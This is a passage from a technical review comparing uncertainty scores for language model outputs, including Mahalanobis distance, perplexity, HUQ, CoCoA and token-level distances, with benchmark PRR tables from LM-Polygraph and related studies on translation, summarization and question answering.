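The advantage of combining the scores depends on the mix of inputs. If 90% of a summarizer's inputs are BBC-style articles and 10% are chats, only 18% of pairs come from different collections, compared with 75% in the experiment, so the same scores would show a much smaller advantage.

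### How certain the gains are

With 400 summaries, tau would have a standard error of about 0.03 if there were no real association. The rank sum beats output RMD alone by 0.03, which could easily be chance, and the entailment model by 0.034, which is also too small a lead to be sure of. Its lead of 0.115 over perplexity is hard to explain by chance. There is no difference between the rank sum and the regression.

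These comparisons are rough because they treat each tau as if it came from a separate sample. All the scores ranked the same 400 summaries, so the taus share some sampling error, which cancels when one is subtracted from another. A paired test, such as repeatedly resampling the summaries and recomputing both taus, would usually give a tighter estimate of the difference. Ren and colleagues report whether each tau differs from zero, but they don't report tests of the differences between taus.

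The standard error within a single summarization collection is about 0.07, so the gain of 0.164 on CNN and Daily Mail articles is suggestive but not conclusive. Similar gains on the other two unfamiliar collections make it more convincing. The translation sets are ten times larger, with standard errors of about 0.02, so the losses on the Koran and IT sets are probably real.

The choice of collections is another source of uncertainty, which more ratings from the same collections wouldn't remove. Most of the pooled gain in summarization depends on distance ranking four groups of text in an order that happened to match their quality. Adding a collection that looked unfamiliar by distance but that the summarizer handled well would reduce that gain.

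The regression may also have had an advantage, because its random training split presumably included graded outputs from the unfamiliar collections. A harder test would be to fit the regression without one collection and then evaluate it on that collection's outputs.

The main finding doesn't depend on the regression, since the rank sum did about as well without graded outputs. But the rank sum also depends partly on the test mix, because its percentiles come from a list of outputs that presumably included the unfamiliar collections. If the list contained only BBC articles, nearly every chat would land at the top percentile of distance, and the score could no longer rank chats against one another.

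Hofmann and colleagues reran only the OOD detection tests, so they did not test the gain from combining the scores. But perplexity did about as well as the usual distance scores for their translation model. If the same held for quality prediction, distance would have less of perplexity's error to correct.

### Likelihood and hallucinated translations

A different kind of experiment also supports perplexity's good results on familiar text. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) tested how well various scores detect hallucinations, which they define as translations with content detached from the source. In one example, a model translated a German complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm into an English sentence about a hotel near the train station.

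They trained a German-to-English translator on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs. After filtering noisy pairs out of the rest, they ran it on the remaining 1.3 million or so familiar sentences. For each detection method, they took the 250 translations it rated worst and another 250 from its worst 0.4%. They removed overlaps and had professional translators label the remaining 3,415 translations. The translators found 2,048 correct translations, 1,073 with less severe errors and 294 hallucinations.

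Average log-likelihood per token, which ranks outputs in the same order as perplexity, was the best hallucination detector that didn't need a reference translation. It performed about as well as a version of COMET that compares each translation with a human reference. COMET-QE, which uses no reference, found fewer than half as many hallucinations as either, although it was good at finding ordinary errors. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the training data for quality estimators rarely includes such extreme failures.

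Which measure works best depends on the kind of hallucination. For translations strongly but not fully detached from the source, likelihood beat even COMET with a reference. For translations that keep repeating a phrase, both versions of COMET did best. Likelihood may be weaker there because a model often assigns a higher probability to a phrase it has already written.

Flagging a translation only when it scores badly on both likelihood and COMET-QE misses nearly 80% of the hallucinations that likelihood finds when used by itself. Requiring two measures to agree is risky when one of them can't detect the fault. When the goal is to catch as many hallucinations as possible, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend flagging any translation that scores badly on either measure.

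Abstaining on every translation that likelihood flags would still discard good output, since 33% of a random sample of 200 flagged translations were correct. Instead, the researchers generated ten new candidates for each flagged translation, with parts of the network randomly switched off, and kept the one that COMET-QE rated highest. This raised the share of correct translations to 85% and cut hallucinations by two thirds. COMET-QE was therefore useful for choosing among candidates, even though it was poor at detecting hallucinations.

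These results call for caution because the labeled translations are only those that at least one method flagged as suspicious, so nobody knows how many hallucinations all the methods missed. The translation model was also small, with about 77 million parameters, and the language pair had plenty of training data. Even so, the results agree with those of Ren and colleagues on their held-out WMT15 sentences, where perplexity predicted quality better than COMET did.

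### Distances between attention patterns

Nearest-neighbor distance can also be measured between attention patterns instead of hidden-state vectors. At each step, a translation model's decoder gives every source token an attention weight, and these weights add up to 1. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) average the weights over all steps to get one attention pattern per translation. They then compute the average distance from this pattern to the closest few patterns from good translations of similar length.

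A simpler version measures how far the attention pattern is from uniform, on the reasoning that a hallucinating translator often attends mostly to a few irrelevant tokens. The combined detector uses the distance from uniform attention when that is extreme, and the distance from good translations otherwise. The paper reports that, on the same German-to-English translations, its detector outperforms all previous detectors that use only the translator's internals, among which it counts model confidence. Distance may therefore add something on familiar text, provided it measures whether the translation is connected to its source and not just whether the text is familiar.

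Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, reanalyzed those translations using all six decoder layers. These are the AUROCs for telling each kind of hallucination from other translations:

| Kind of hallucination | Distance from uniform attention | Distance from good translations' attention |
|---|---|---|
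| Fully detached | 0.937 | 0.801 |
| Strongly detached | 0.629 | 0.770 |
| Repetitive | 0.568 | 0.790 |

The two distances detect different faults, as they must for combining them to be useful. A single figure for all hallucinations would not show which faults each distance detects well.

Another internal signal is how much each source token contributes to the output. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) describes a small detector built from these contributions. It outperformed classifiers based on quality estimation for both English-to-Chinese and German-to-English translation.

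Success on translation hallucinations doesn't carry over well to summaries. Onyshchuk and colleagues applied an attention-distance detector to 1,116 summaries labeled for faithfulness to their source articles. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected, so guessing gives 50%. The detector reached 57.2% on CNN/DailyMail and 57.6% on XSum. MiniCheck, a separate model trained to check facts against a source, reached 69.9% and 74.3%.

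Their explanation is that a summarizer can attend to the right part of an article and still misstate what it says. Hidden-state distance may miss similar errors. It can flag a copyright notice because the whole text is unlike a news summary, but a summary that swaps the attacker's and victim's names would have nearly the same average vector as a correct one.

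## What the LM-Polygraph benchmark found

Ren and colleagues tested models built for one task, and most of their gain came from distinguishing one dataset from another. The LM-Polygraph experiments are a harder test of distance because they use general-purpose, decoder-only language models and draw the reference texts from the same dataset as the test inputs. In these experiments, distance alone hardly predicts output quality on most tasks, and combining it with likelihood rarely helps.

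### How the benchmark works

LM-Polygraph is a Python package that computes many uncertainty scores for the same outputs, so that researchers can compare them fairly. It covers four main families of methods:

- Information-based methods use the token probabilities of a single output. Sequence probability and perplexity belong to this family.
- Sample-diversity methods generate several answers to the same input and measure how much they differ.
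- Density-based methods measure how far an output's hidden states lie from those of reference texts. The package includes MD, RMD and robust density estimation, and it also lists HUQ here.
- Reflexive methods ask the model whether its answer is right, or how confident it is.

The 2023 paper that introduced *LM-Polygraph* tested two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and its chat version Vicuna, on six datasets. Vashurin and colleagues later built a larger benchmark with eleven tasks. Four of these involve checking individual claims in generated biographies, in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. The package computes distance scores only for whole outputs, so the results for distance come from the other seven tasks:

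- CoQA, questions about a passage, asked as a conversation
- TriviaQA, short factual questions
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects
- GSM8K, school mathematics problems
- XSum, the BBC summaries
- WMT14 French-English and WMT19 German-English translation

The models are Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, both without instruction tuning. The researchers fitted the distance scores on 1,000 examples reserved from each dataset's training set. Each output's vector is the average of the decoder's last-layer states over the generated tokens. For most datasets, the researchers used up to 2,000 test examples. They calculated the PRR only for rejection rates up to 50%, since few operators would withhold more than half of all outputs.

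### Distance on its own

These are the PRRs for Stable LM. Quality is measured by AlignScore for CoQA and TriviaQA, by accuracy for MMLU and GSM8K, and by COMET for translation.

| Task | Sequence probability | Perplexity | MD | RMD | Robust density | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.28 | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.55 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.55 |
| MMLU | 0.52 | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.13 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
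| GSM8K | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | −0.24 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.11 | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| XSum, AlignScore | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.59 | −0.29 |
| French-English | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| German-English | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

And these are the same results for Mistral:

| Task | Sequence probability | Perplexity | MD | RMD | Robust density | HUQ |
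|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.33 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.64 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.64 |
| MMLU | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| GSM8K | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| XSum, AlignScore | 0.06 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.35 |
| French-English | 0.31 | 0.37 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
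| German-English | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.16 | 0.49 |

Averaged over the four question-answering tasks, Mahalanobis distance (MD) has a prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of 0.02 for Stable LM and 0.04 for Mistral, compared with 0.43 and 0.48 for sequence probability. On TriviaQA, rejecting the answers with the highest MD leaves a slightly worse set than rejecting at random. Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD), which subtracts a background distance, doesn't help with question answering, with average PRRs of 0.00 and 0.02.

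GSM8K is the exception. All three distance scores predict which solutions are wrong, and for Mistral they do so better than perplexity does.

The XSum results deserve little weight. The average AlignScore was only 0.03 for Stable LM's summaries and 0.07 for Mistral's, so by that measure nearly every summary failed, and a small number of better ones probably determine the PRR. Distance looks competitive with likelihood on XSum mainly because likelihood does so badly.

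On translation, the gap between distance and likelihood depends on the quality measure. With AlignScore instead of COMET, sequence probability drops to about 0.1 for both models and both language pairs, and RMD scores almost the same for Stable LM, at 0.09 and 0.10. A good sample-diversity score reaches 0.21 and 0.31 on the same translations, so neither sequence probability nor RMD does well, though both take less compute.

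Distance scores perform well below trivial baselines in selective generation, according to Vazhentsev and colleagues, who tried to improve these scores in their 2025 work on Llama and Gemma.

### Where HUQ beats its likelihood component

Neither paper specifies which likelihood score HUQ uses, but HUQ's results match those of perplexity far more often than those of sequence probability. Across the larger benchmark's twenty combinations of model, dataset and quality measure, HUQ does better than perplexity in four, worse in five, and the same to two decimal places in eleven.

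So many ties suggest that distance had little effect on HUQ's rankings. Some of HUQ's settings rank outputs exactly as likelihood does, and tuning would end up close to those settings if distance didn't help. If that happened, HUQ's good average is weak evidence about the value of distance.

HUQ's clearest gains are on GSM8K, where distance is informative. For Stable LM, HUQ scores 0.50, compared with 0.43 for perplexity and 0.29 for MD. For Mistral, it scores 0.48, compared with 0.31 for perplexity and 0.38 for MD. But sequence probability alone scores 0.47 for Mistral, so switching from perplexity to sequence probability could produce most of HUQ's gain there. Testing a version of HUQ that uses sequence probability would show whether distance adds anything to that score.

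HUQ also has one large win and three large losses on XSum, which are hard to interpret. For Mistral, its PRR with AlignScore is −0.35, well below the scores for both perplexity and MD. HUQ's two XSum results for Mistral are nearly equal to those of TokenSAR, a weighted form of perplexity that scores close to ordinary perplexity on all of Mistral's other tasks. HUQ's likelihood component on XSum may therefore not be the perplexity in the table.

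Sequence probability has a higher average than HUQ for both models, in question answering and in summarization and translation. The margins are small, between 0.01 and 0.04. Someone choosing a single score that takes little compute would do slightly better on these tasks with sequence probability, which needs no reference texts or tuning.

The 2023 results are worse for HUQ. These are the PRRs for Llama 2, with quality measured by ROUGE-L. In AESLC, the model writes subject lines for emails, and bAbI consists of simple artificial reasoning questions.

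| Task | Sequence probability | Perplexity | MD | RMD | HUQ with MD | HUQ with RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AESLC | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| XSum | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| CoQA | 0.44 | 0.32 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| bAbI | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| German-English | 0.44 | 0.43 | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| French-English | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

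Neither version of HUQ beats perplexity on any dataset when quality is measured by ROUGE-L, for Llama 2 or for Vicuna. On French-English translation, combining perplexity with MD lowers the PRR from 0.40 to 0.13. Robust density estimation on its own does about as badly as MD, with values between −0.08 and 0.30 for Llama 2. When quality is measured by BERTScore, which compares texts by their word vectors, HUQ beats perplexity in a few cases. The largest improvement is on CoQA with Vicuna, where both methods are still worse than random.

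Vashurin and colleagues also grouped outputs from all seven tasks by length, and HUQ did much worse on the longer ones. For outputs of one or two characters, HUQ's PRR is 0.63 and perplexity's is 0.71. For outputs of 25 to 85 characters, HUQ's is 0.02 and perplexity's is 0.56. This contrasts with the near-ties within individual tasks, probably because HUQ turns scores into ranks against each task's own reference outputs. A rank of 60 among translations doesn't imply the same quality as a rank of 60 among mathematics solutions, so the ranks are unreliable when the tasks are pooled. A system that handles several tasks would have the same problem.

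### Why distance does so poorly

Researchers have several plausible explanations, and more than one could be right. The benchmark wasn't designed to test them against each other, but its results are relevant to some of them.

The best-supported explanation is that the test sets contain little shift. TriviaQA's test questions resemble its training questions, so distance has hardly any unfamiliar inputs to detect. Ren and colleagues' summarization results also suggest this, since output RMD was weak on familiar BBC articles. Nobody has confirmed the explanation within LM-Polygraph by adding unfamiliar inputs to the same tasks. It also can't be the whole explanation, because distance works on GSM8K, which has no deliberate shift either.

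Another explanation is that the reference set no longer represents what the model has learned. Mistral's training data are undisclosed, so the benchmark substitutes 1,000 examples from each task. A question about an obscure river may look just like other trivia questions even if the model never learned the answer, and an oddly worded question may be easy. A sample of the real pretraining data would probably be too varied for one Gaussian. This explanation is convincing but untested. A direct test would use a model with public training data to compare reference sets drawn from the task with sets drawn from pretraining.

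Averaging over tokens could also hide local errors. If a 50-token translation has one wrong name, the wrong token contributes only a fiftieth of the average vector. But if averaging were the main problem, distance would work best on short answers and worst on long ones, and the benchmark shows nearly the reverse. MD is useless on MMLU and TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long, and works best on GSM8K, which has by far the longest reference answers, at about 129 tokens on average. Errors in mathematics may spread through the rest of a solution and so still affect the average, which would reconcile these results with the averaging explanation. Testing this properly requires token-level distances.

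Final-layer states may be a poor choice. The last layer feeds the prediction of the next token, so it may retain more about wording than about whether the model had the relevant knowledge. The benchmark has no results for other layers. In the earlier experiments with encoder-decoder models, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that averaging the last layer was the most stable option, which is mild evidence against this explanation, but decoder-only models could behave differently. The benchmark also uses only generated tokens and leaves out the prompt, although Ren and colleagues found input distance more useful than output distance for translation.

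The number of reference examples is a more technical problem, and possibly a serious one. Mistral's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. A thousand examples can vary in at most 999 directions around their mean, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,097 directions. Any implementation must therefore correct the covariance matrix before inverting it, and the correction determines how much those directions affect the distance. Ren and colleagues had enough examples to avoid this problem.

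Robust density estimation partly tests whether a shortage of examples explains MD's failure, because it compresses the vectors before estimating their covariance. In question answering it does better than MD, averaging 0.10 and 0.14 for the two models, compared with MD's 0.02 and 0.04. In summarization and translation it does worse, averaging −0.09 and −0.08, compared with MD's 0.04 for both models. A shortage of examples may explain some of the failure, but compression alone doesn't fix it. Refitting MD with 10,000 or more examples per task would be an easy and informative experiment.

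### Combining likelihood with agreement among samples

If distance adds so little, likelihood may need a different partner. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, pair it with agreement among sampled answers. The method has four steps:

1. Generate the output that the user would see, and compute a likelihood score for it, such as −log P or its per-token average.
2. Sample M more outputs for the same input.
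3. Measure how similar each sample is to the original output, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply the likelihood score by the average dissimilarity.

As a formula, with g for similarity, y for the original output and yᵢ for the i-th sample:

CoCoA = u(y) × [(1 − g(y, y₁)) + … + (1 − g(y, y_M))] / M

The similarity comes from a separate neural network trained to judge how close two sentences are in meaning. The score compares the samples only with the original output, so it applies specifically to the text the user will see. A variant that averages the similarity of every pair of outputs did worse overall.

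Suppose one translation has a −log P of 10 and an average dissimilarity of 0.1, while another has 5 and 0.6. Their CoCoA scores are 1 and 3, so the second is riskier even though the model gave it a higher probability. The first is an unlikely wording of a meaning that recurs across the model's other outputs, while the second differs in meaning from most of them.

These are average PRRs for outputs each model produces by taking the most probable token at every step. SAR is an earlier method that also combines token probabilities with agreement among samples.

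| Model and task | Sequence probability | CoCoA with it | Perplexity | CoCoA with it | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, question answering | 0.409 | 0.451 | 0.381 | 0.454 | 0.414 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 0.399 | 0.519 | 0.386 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summarization | 0.328 | 0.378 | 0.369 | 0.387 | 0.077 |
| Mistral 7B, question answering | 0.475 | 0.509 | 0.424 | 0.494 | 0.462 |
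| Mistral 7B, translation | 0.383 | 0.497 | 0.427 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Mistral 7B, summarization | 0.287 | 0.330 | 0.204 | 0.286 | 0.094 |
| Falcon 3 7B, question answering | 0.475 | 0.511 | 0.456 | 0.523 | 0.481 |
| Falcon 3 7B, translation | 0.356 | 0.505 | 0.450 | 0.508 | 0.458 |
| Falcon 3 7B, summarization | 0.201 | 0.257 | 0.155 | 0.229 | 0.144 |

CoCoA improves on its likelihood component in every row, with the largest gains in translation. HUQ improves much less consistently. The seven datasets are the same as in the larger benchmark, but the summarization figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because AlignScore here compares the summary with the article. Mistral's XSum summaries average 0.80 on this measure.

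On XSum with Llama, the dissimilarity term has a PRR of only 0.024 by itself, but multiplying −log P by it raises the PRR from 0.328 to 0.378. On CoQA and TriviaQA with the same model, the dissimilarity term works slightly better alone than in the product.

The paper also reports results for adding the two scores. With sequence probability, the sum averages about 0.40 on Llama's translations, practically the same as sequence probability alone, while the product reaches 0.519. The paper attributes the sum's weakness to a loss of interaction between the terms. A simpler cause is probably the difference in scale, which also prevents adding raw distance to perplexity. In the example above, the sums would be 10.1 and 5.6, so the order depends almost entirely on −log P. With the per-token average, which is much smaller, the sum does nearly as well as the product. The product avoids the scale problem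 because multiplying every dissimilarity by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged.

The same rule could combine likelihood with MD, which is never negative, though the paper doesn't try this. RMD can be negative, so it would need adjustment before being used in a product. At an RMD of −10, for example, raising perplexity from 2 to 4 would lower the product from −20 to −40, making the less probable output look safer.

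Results also depend on how the system chooses its output. The paper also reports tests in which the system outputs the most probable of several samples, which can be a poor choice for long answers. Falcon's accuracy on GSM8K falls from 0.776 to 0.205 when the system chooses by raw probability, and to 0.593 when it chooses by length-normalized probability. In those tests, the PRR of CoCoA with perplexity on GSM8K for Falcon rises from 0.478 to a perfect 1.000, because the system produces so many bad answers that are obvious enough to reject.

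The choice of similarity measure also matters. With perplexity, using AlignScore to compare samples raises Llama's XSum result from 0.387 to 0.422. But that test also uses AlignScore to measure quality, so the same errors may affect both the comparison and the quality score, and part of the gain could be an artifact.

CoCoA's main disadvantage is the amount of computation it needs. With ten samples, a system generates eleven outputs instead of one and runs the similarity network ten times. Vashurin and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that small sample sets may miss some of the variety in what a model could write. Hidden-state distance needs only one pass and a stored reference, so it would still be attractive if it worked. A service that answers requests one at a time can generate CoCoA's samples in parallel to limit the delay, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

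### When the question causes the uncertainty

A score can also fail when the uncertainty comes from the question rather than from the model's knowledge. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues tested this with LM-Polygraph in *Why Don't You Know?* (April 2026). They started from questions with several correct answers and made three versions of each. The first has a single correct answer, the second accepts any of several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third leaves out so much context that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. GPT-5 rewrote the questions and human annotators checked them, producing 539 sets of three.

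The study combines these questions into four settings:

- Knowledge only, with the single-answer questions
- Several valid answers, with the questions that accept any of them
- Ambiguity, with the single-answer and unanswerable questions mixed
- Everything, with all three versions mixed

Gemma, Qwen, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Llama answered the questions. GPT-5 graded the answers, and for the unanswerable questions it counted only a request for clarification as correct. The table gives PRRs averaged over the models, with rejection rates up to 75%. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups. Semantic density also combines probabilities with similarity between samples. The verbalized score is the confidence the model gives when asked for it in a second turn.

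| Score | Knowledge only | Several valid answers | Ambiguity | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.372 |
| Sample agreement alone | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.596 | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.410 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
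| Verbalized confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All sixteen methods in the study perform worse in every other setting than when knowledge is the only source of uncertainty. Semantic density scores highest in the knowledge-only setting, but its score drops by 0.252 when questions have several valid answers. The score for verbalized confidence drops by 0.349 on average, but results differ widely between models. In the knowledge-only setting, it scores 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.427 for the smaller Llama.

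When a question has several valid answers, likelihood and sample agreement both make good outputs look risky. If a model gives ten correct answers a probability of 0.1 each, whichever one it writes has a −log P of 2.3, compared with nearly 0 for a model that puts almost all its probability on a single answer. The first model's samples will also disagree with one another, even though they are all correct.

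When a question was ambiguous, the models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation instead, often with high probability and the same answer in every sample. Their uncertainty scores tended to be lower on these questions than on ordinary questions they got wrong.

In both cases, likelihood and agreement are wrong in the same way, so combining them can't correct the error. CoCoA beats plain sequence probability by 0.016 on knowledge questions alone but trails it by 0.005 when all three kinds of question are mixed, so the extra samples don't help there. But these are short factual questions, and Goloburda and colleagues did not test translation, where CoCoA gained most, or models that reason at length before answering.

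The study includes no distance score because it leaves out all methods that use hidden states. The researchers wanted methods that need only token probabilities and sampled outputs, and GPT-4.1's hidden states are not public. Distance would not necessarily make the same errors as the other two signals, since it doesn't depend on the spread of probability or on disagreement between samples. It could flag an ambiguous question if missing context moved the hidden states away from those of clear questions. Testing this would require fitting a reference set on the clear questions and scoring the ambiguous ones against it.

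## Token-level distances combined with sequence probability in language models

In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, a score that averaged an answer's hidden states into one vector and measured that vector's distance hardly predicted quality. Working with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, Vazhentsev and colleagues instead measured a distance for every token and then averaged the distances. They also used every layer instead of only the last, drew the reference set from the model's own good answers, and trained a regression to predict quality from the distances. With sequence probability added, that regression had the best average rank of the fourteen scores they compared on eleven datasets. It takes some work to separate how much distance, likelihood and the graded training answers each contributed to the improvement.

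### From token vectors to a distance at each layer

Vazhentsev and colleagues first have the model answer a set of training prompts, then score the answers with a quality measure. They keep only answers that exactly match the reference for SciQ, CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K, and answers with an AlignScore above 0.3 for the other six datasets. They use the model's own answers because the pretraining data are usually not public and the model may perform poorly on some of them. A small distance means the hidden states resemble those the model produced when it answered similar prompts well.

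At every layer, they fit a Gaussian to the vectors of all tokens in the answers they kept. To score a new answer of T tokens, they compute the MD of each token's vector h at that layer and take the mean:

ATMD = [MD(h₁) + MD(h₂) + … + MD(h_T)] / T

ATMD is the average token-level Mahalanobis distance. ATRMD averages the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) instead. Its background Gaussian is fitted to all the tokens the model generates for a separate set of prompts, whether the answers are good or bad.

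Averaging last keeps information that averaging first discards. If both calculations use the same Gaussian, then

mean of the token distances = distance of the mean vector + spread of the tokens around the mean vector

where the inverse covariance scales the spread in the same way as the distance. The spread matters in the example from Hofmann and colleagues, where familiar and unfamiliar texts have different tokens but the same average. Suppose the familiar tokens scatter around (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with a variance of 0.01 in each direction. A familiar token at (1, 1) then has an MD of about 1, and an unfamiliar one at (−1, 1) has an MD of 200, so token-level distances separate the two kinds of text easily.

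Token vectors also make the covariance easier to estimate. A thousand answers of 50 tokens each provide 50,000 vectors instead of 1,000, although vectors from the same answer are correlated and so add less information than independent ones. Short answers provide far fewer vectors. On MMLU, where outputs have at most three tokens, 5,000 training questions give at most 15,000.

Averaging the distances still dilutes local errors, such as one wrong name in a long answer.

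### Which layers and which reference answers work

Vazhentsev and colleagues computed the PRR of each distance score at many layers of both models. Distances between averaged vectors were close to useless at all of these layers, except on GSM8K, and usually did better at the last layer than at inner ones. A poor choice of layer therefore doesn't explain why those distances failed in the LM-Polygraph benchmark.

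Token-level distances did better than distances based on averaged vectors on every dataset except SAMSum, where all the distance scores performed about equally. Token-level distances usually worked best in the middle layers. For ATMD on Gemma, the exceptions were SAMSum and MMLU, where the last layer was best.

Restricting the reference set to good answers also raised PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. If a model answers many questions badly, bad answers look typical under a Gaussian fitted to all its answers, which may be why the restriction helped so much. The exact cutoff made little difference on most datasets. On MedQUAD, an AlignScore cutoff of 0.3 was clearly better than 0.1, which let in wrong answers, or 0.8, which excluded some right ones.

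ATMD and ATRMD with selected answers are not fully unsupervised, even before any regression, because someone has to grade the answers. Only the raw versions, which keep every answer, need no grades.

### Why the training data are split in two

The best layer varies by task, so SATRMD uses distances from all layers. It compresses them to ten components and applies the regression described earlier. SATMD does the same with ATMD. SATRMD+MSP adds sequence probability as a feature in the regression, while HUQ-SATRMD combines SATRMD's prediction with sequence probability using the HUQ rule.

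The training procedure fits the Gaussians on one part of the graded answers and the regression on the other. Without this split, the regression would give distance too much weight. Good answers in the training set help determine where the Gaussian lies, so they end up closer to it than equally good new answers would. The selection step excludes bad answers from that fit, so their distances don't shrink in the same way. The gap in distance between good and bad answers would therefore be larger in the training data than in new data.

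The effect can be large with long vectors. If 10,000 independent vectors of 4,096 numbers follow a Gaussian, their average MD from the Gaussian fitted to them is about 4,096. New vectors from the same source average about 6,900.

After training the regression, Vazhentsev and colleagues refit the Gaussians on both parts to use all the data. This improves the estimates but slightly changes the features. In the same example, doubling the number of vectors lowers the average distance of new vectors from 6,900 to about 5,200. If all distances shrank by the same factor, ranking by distance alone would not change, but sequence probability would gain weight relative to distance in SATRMD+MSP.

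Results were stable with more than five components. Ten or twenty worked best on most datasets, but two were slightly better on CNN/DailyMail and TruthfulQA.

### Results on eleven datasets

These are the PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Dataset and quality measure | Sequence probability | SAPLMA | SATRMD | HUQ-SATRMD | SATRMD+MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, ROUGE-L | −0.343 | 0.144 | 0.389 | 0.395 | 0.372 |
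| XSum, AlignScore | −0.128 | 0.129 | 0.181 | 0.187 | 0.179 |
| SAMSum, ROUGE-L | 0.452 | 0.243 | 0.338 | 0.486 | 0.383 |
| SAMSum, AlignScore | 0.218 | 0.313 | 0.282 | 0.297 | 0.408 |
| CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L | 0.021 | 0.126 | 0.138 | 0.126 | 0.135 |
| CNN/DailyMail, AlignScore | 0.096 | 0.179 | −0.004 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| PubMedQA, ROUGE-L | −0.155 | 0.240 | 0.351 | 0.351 | 0.372 |
| PubMedQA, AlignScore | −0.011 | 0.155 | 0.213 | 0.211 | 0.202 |
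| MedQUAD, ROUGE-L | 0.297 | 0.407 | 0.459 | 0.386 | 0.466 |
| MedQUAD, AlignScore | 0.356 | 0.490 | 0.559 | 0.506 | 0.575 |
| TruthfulQA, AlignScore | 0.277 | 0.112 | 0.251 | 0.308 | 0.353 |
| CoQA, AlignScore | 0.450 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.450 | 0.419 |
| SciQ, AlignScore | 0.582 | 0.388 | 0.542 | 0.653 | 0.542 |
| TriviaQA, AlignScore | 0.687 | 0.522 | 0.394 | 0.646 | 0.702 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 0.380 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.592 | 0.642 |
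| MMLU, accuracy | 0.405 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.609 | 0.816 |

SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell proposed in 2023, is a small neural network that predicts from a model's hidden states whether the model's answer is true. Like SATRMD, it learns from graded answers, but it does not compute any distance.

The next table summarizes the results for both models. The mean rank is a score's average position among the fourteen scores that Vazhentsev and colleagues compared, so lower is better. SATRMD without likelihood was not one of the fourteen.

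| Score | Llama: mean rank | Llama: average PRR | Gemma: mean rank | Gemma: average PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATRMD+MSP | 2.94 | 0.411 | 3.31 | 0.449 |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 3.44 | 0.391 | 3.62 | 0.426 |
| SATRMD | – | 0.345 | – | 0.371 |
| SAPLMA | 5.50 | 0.288 | 5.19 | 0.358 |
| SAR | 6.50 | 0.248 | 6.38 | 0.263 |
| Sequence probability | 7.81 | 0.224 | 8.81 | 0.143 |

SAR had the best mean rank among the unsupervised methods on both models. Both combined scores clearly beat it and don't need extra samples from the model.

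The combined methods fail mainly on CNN/DailyMail. With Llama and AlignScore, SATRMD+MSP scores 0.016 and HUQ-SATRMD 0.048, while plain perplexity scores 0.242. With Gemma and ROUGE-L, SATRMD+MSP is slightly worse than random, at −0.048. Token probabilities evidently contain useful information about Llama's summaries that SATRMD+MSP fails to use. One likely reason is that these summaries can be up to 128 tokens long, and a linear regression can make little use of the raw probability of such long texts.

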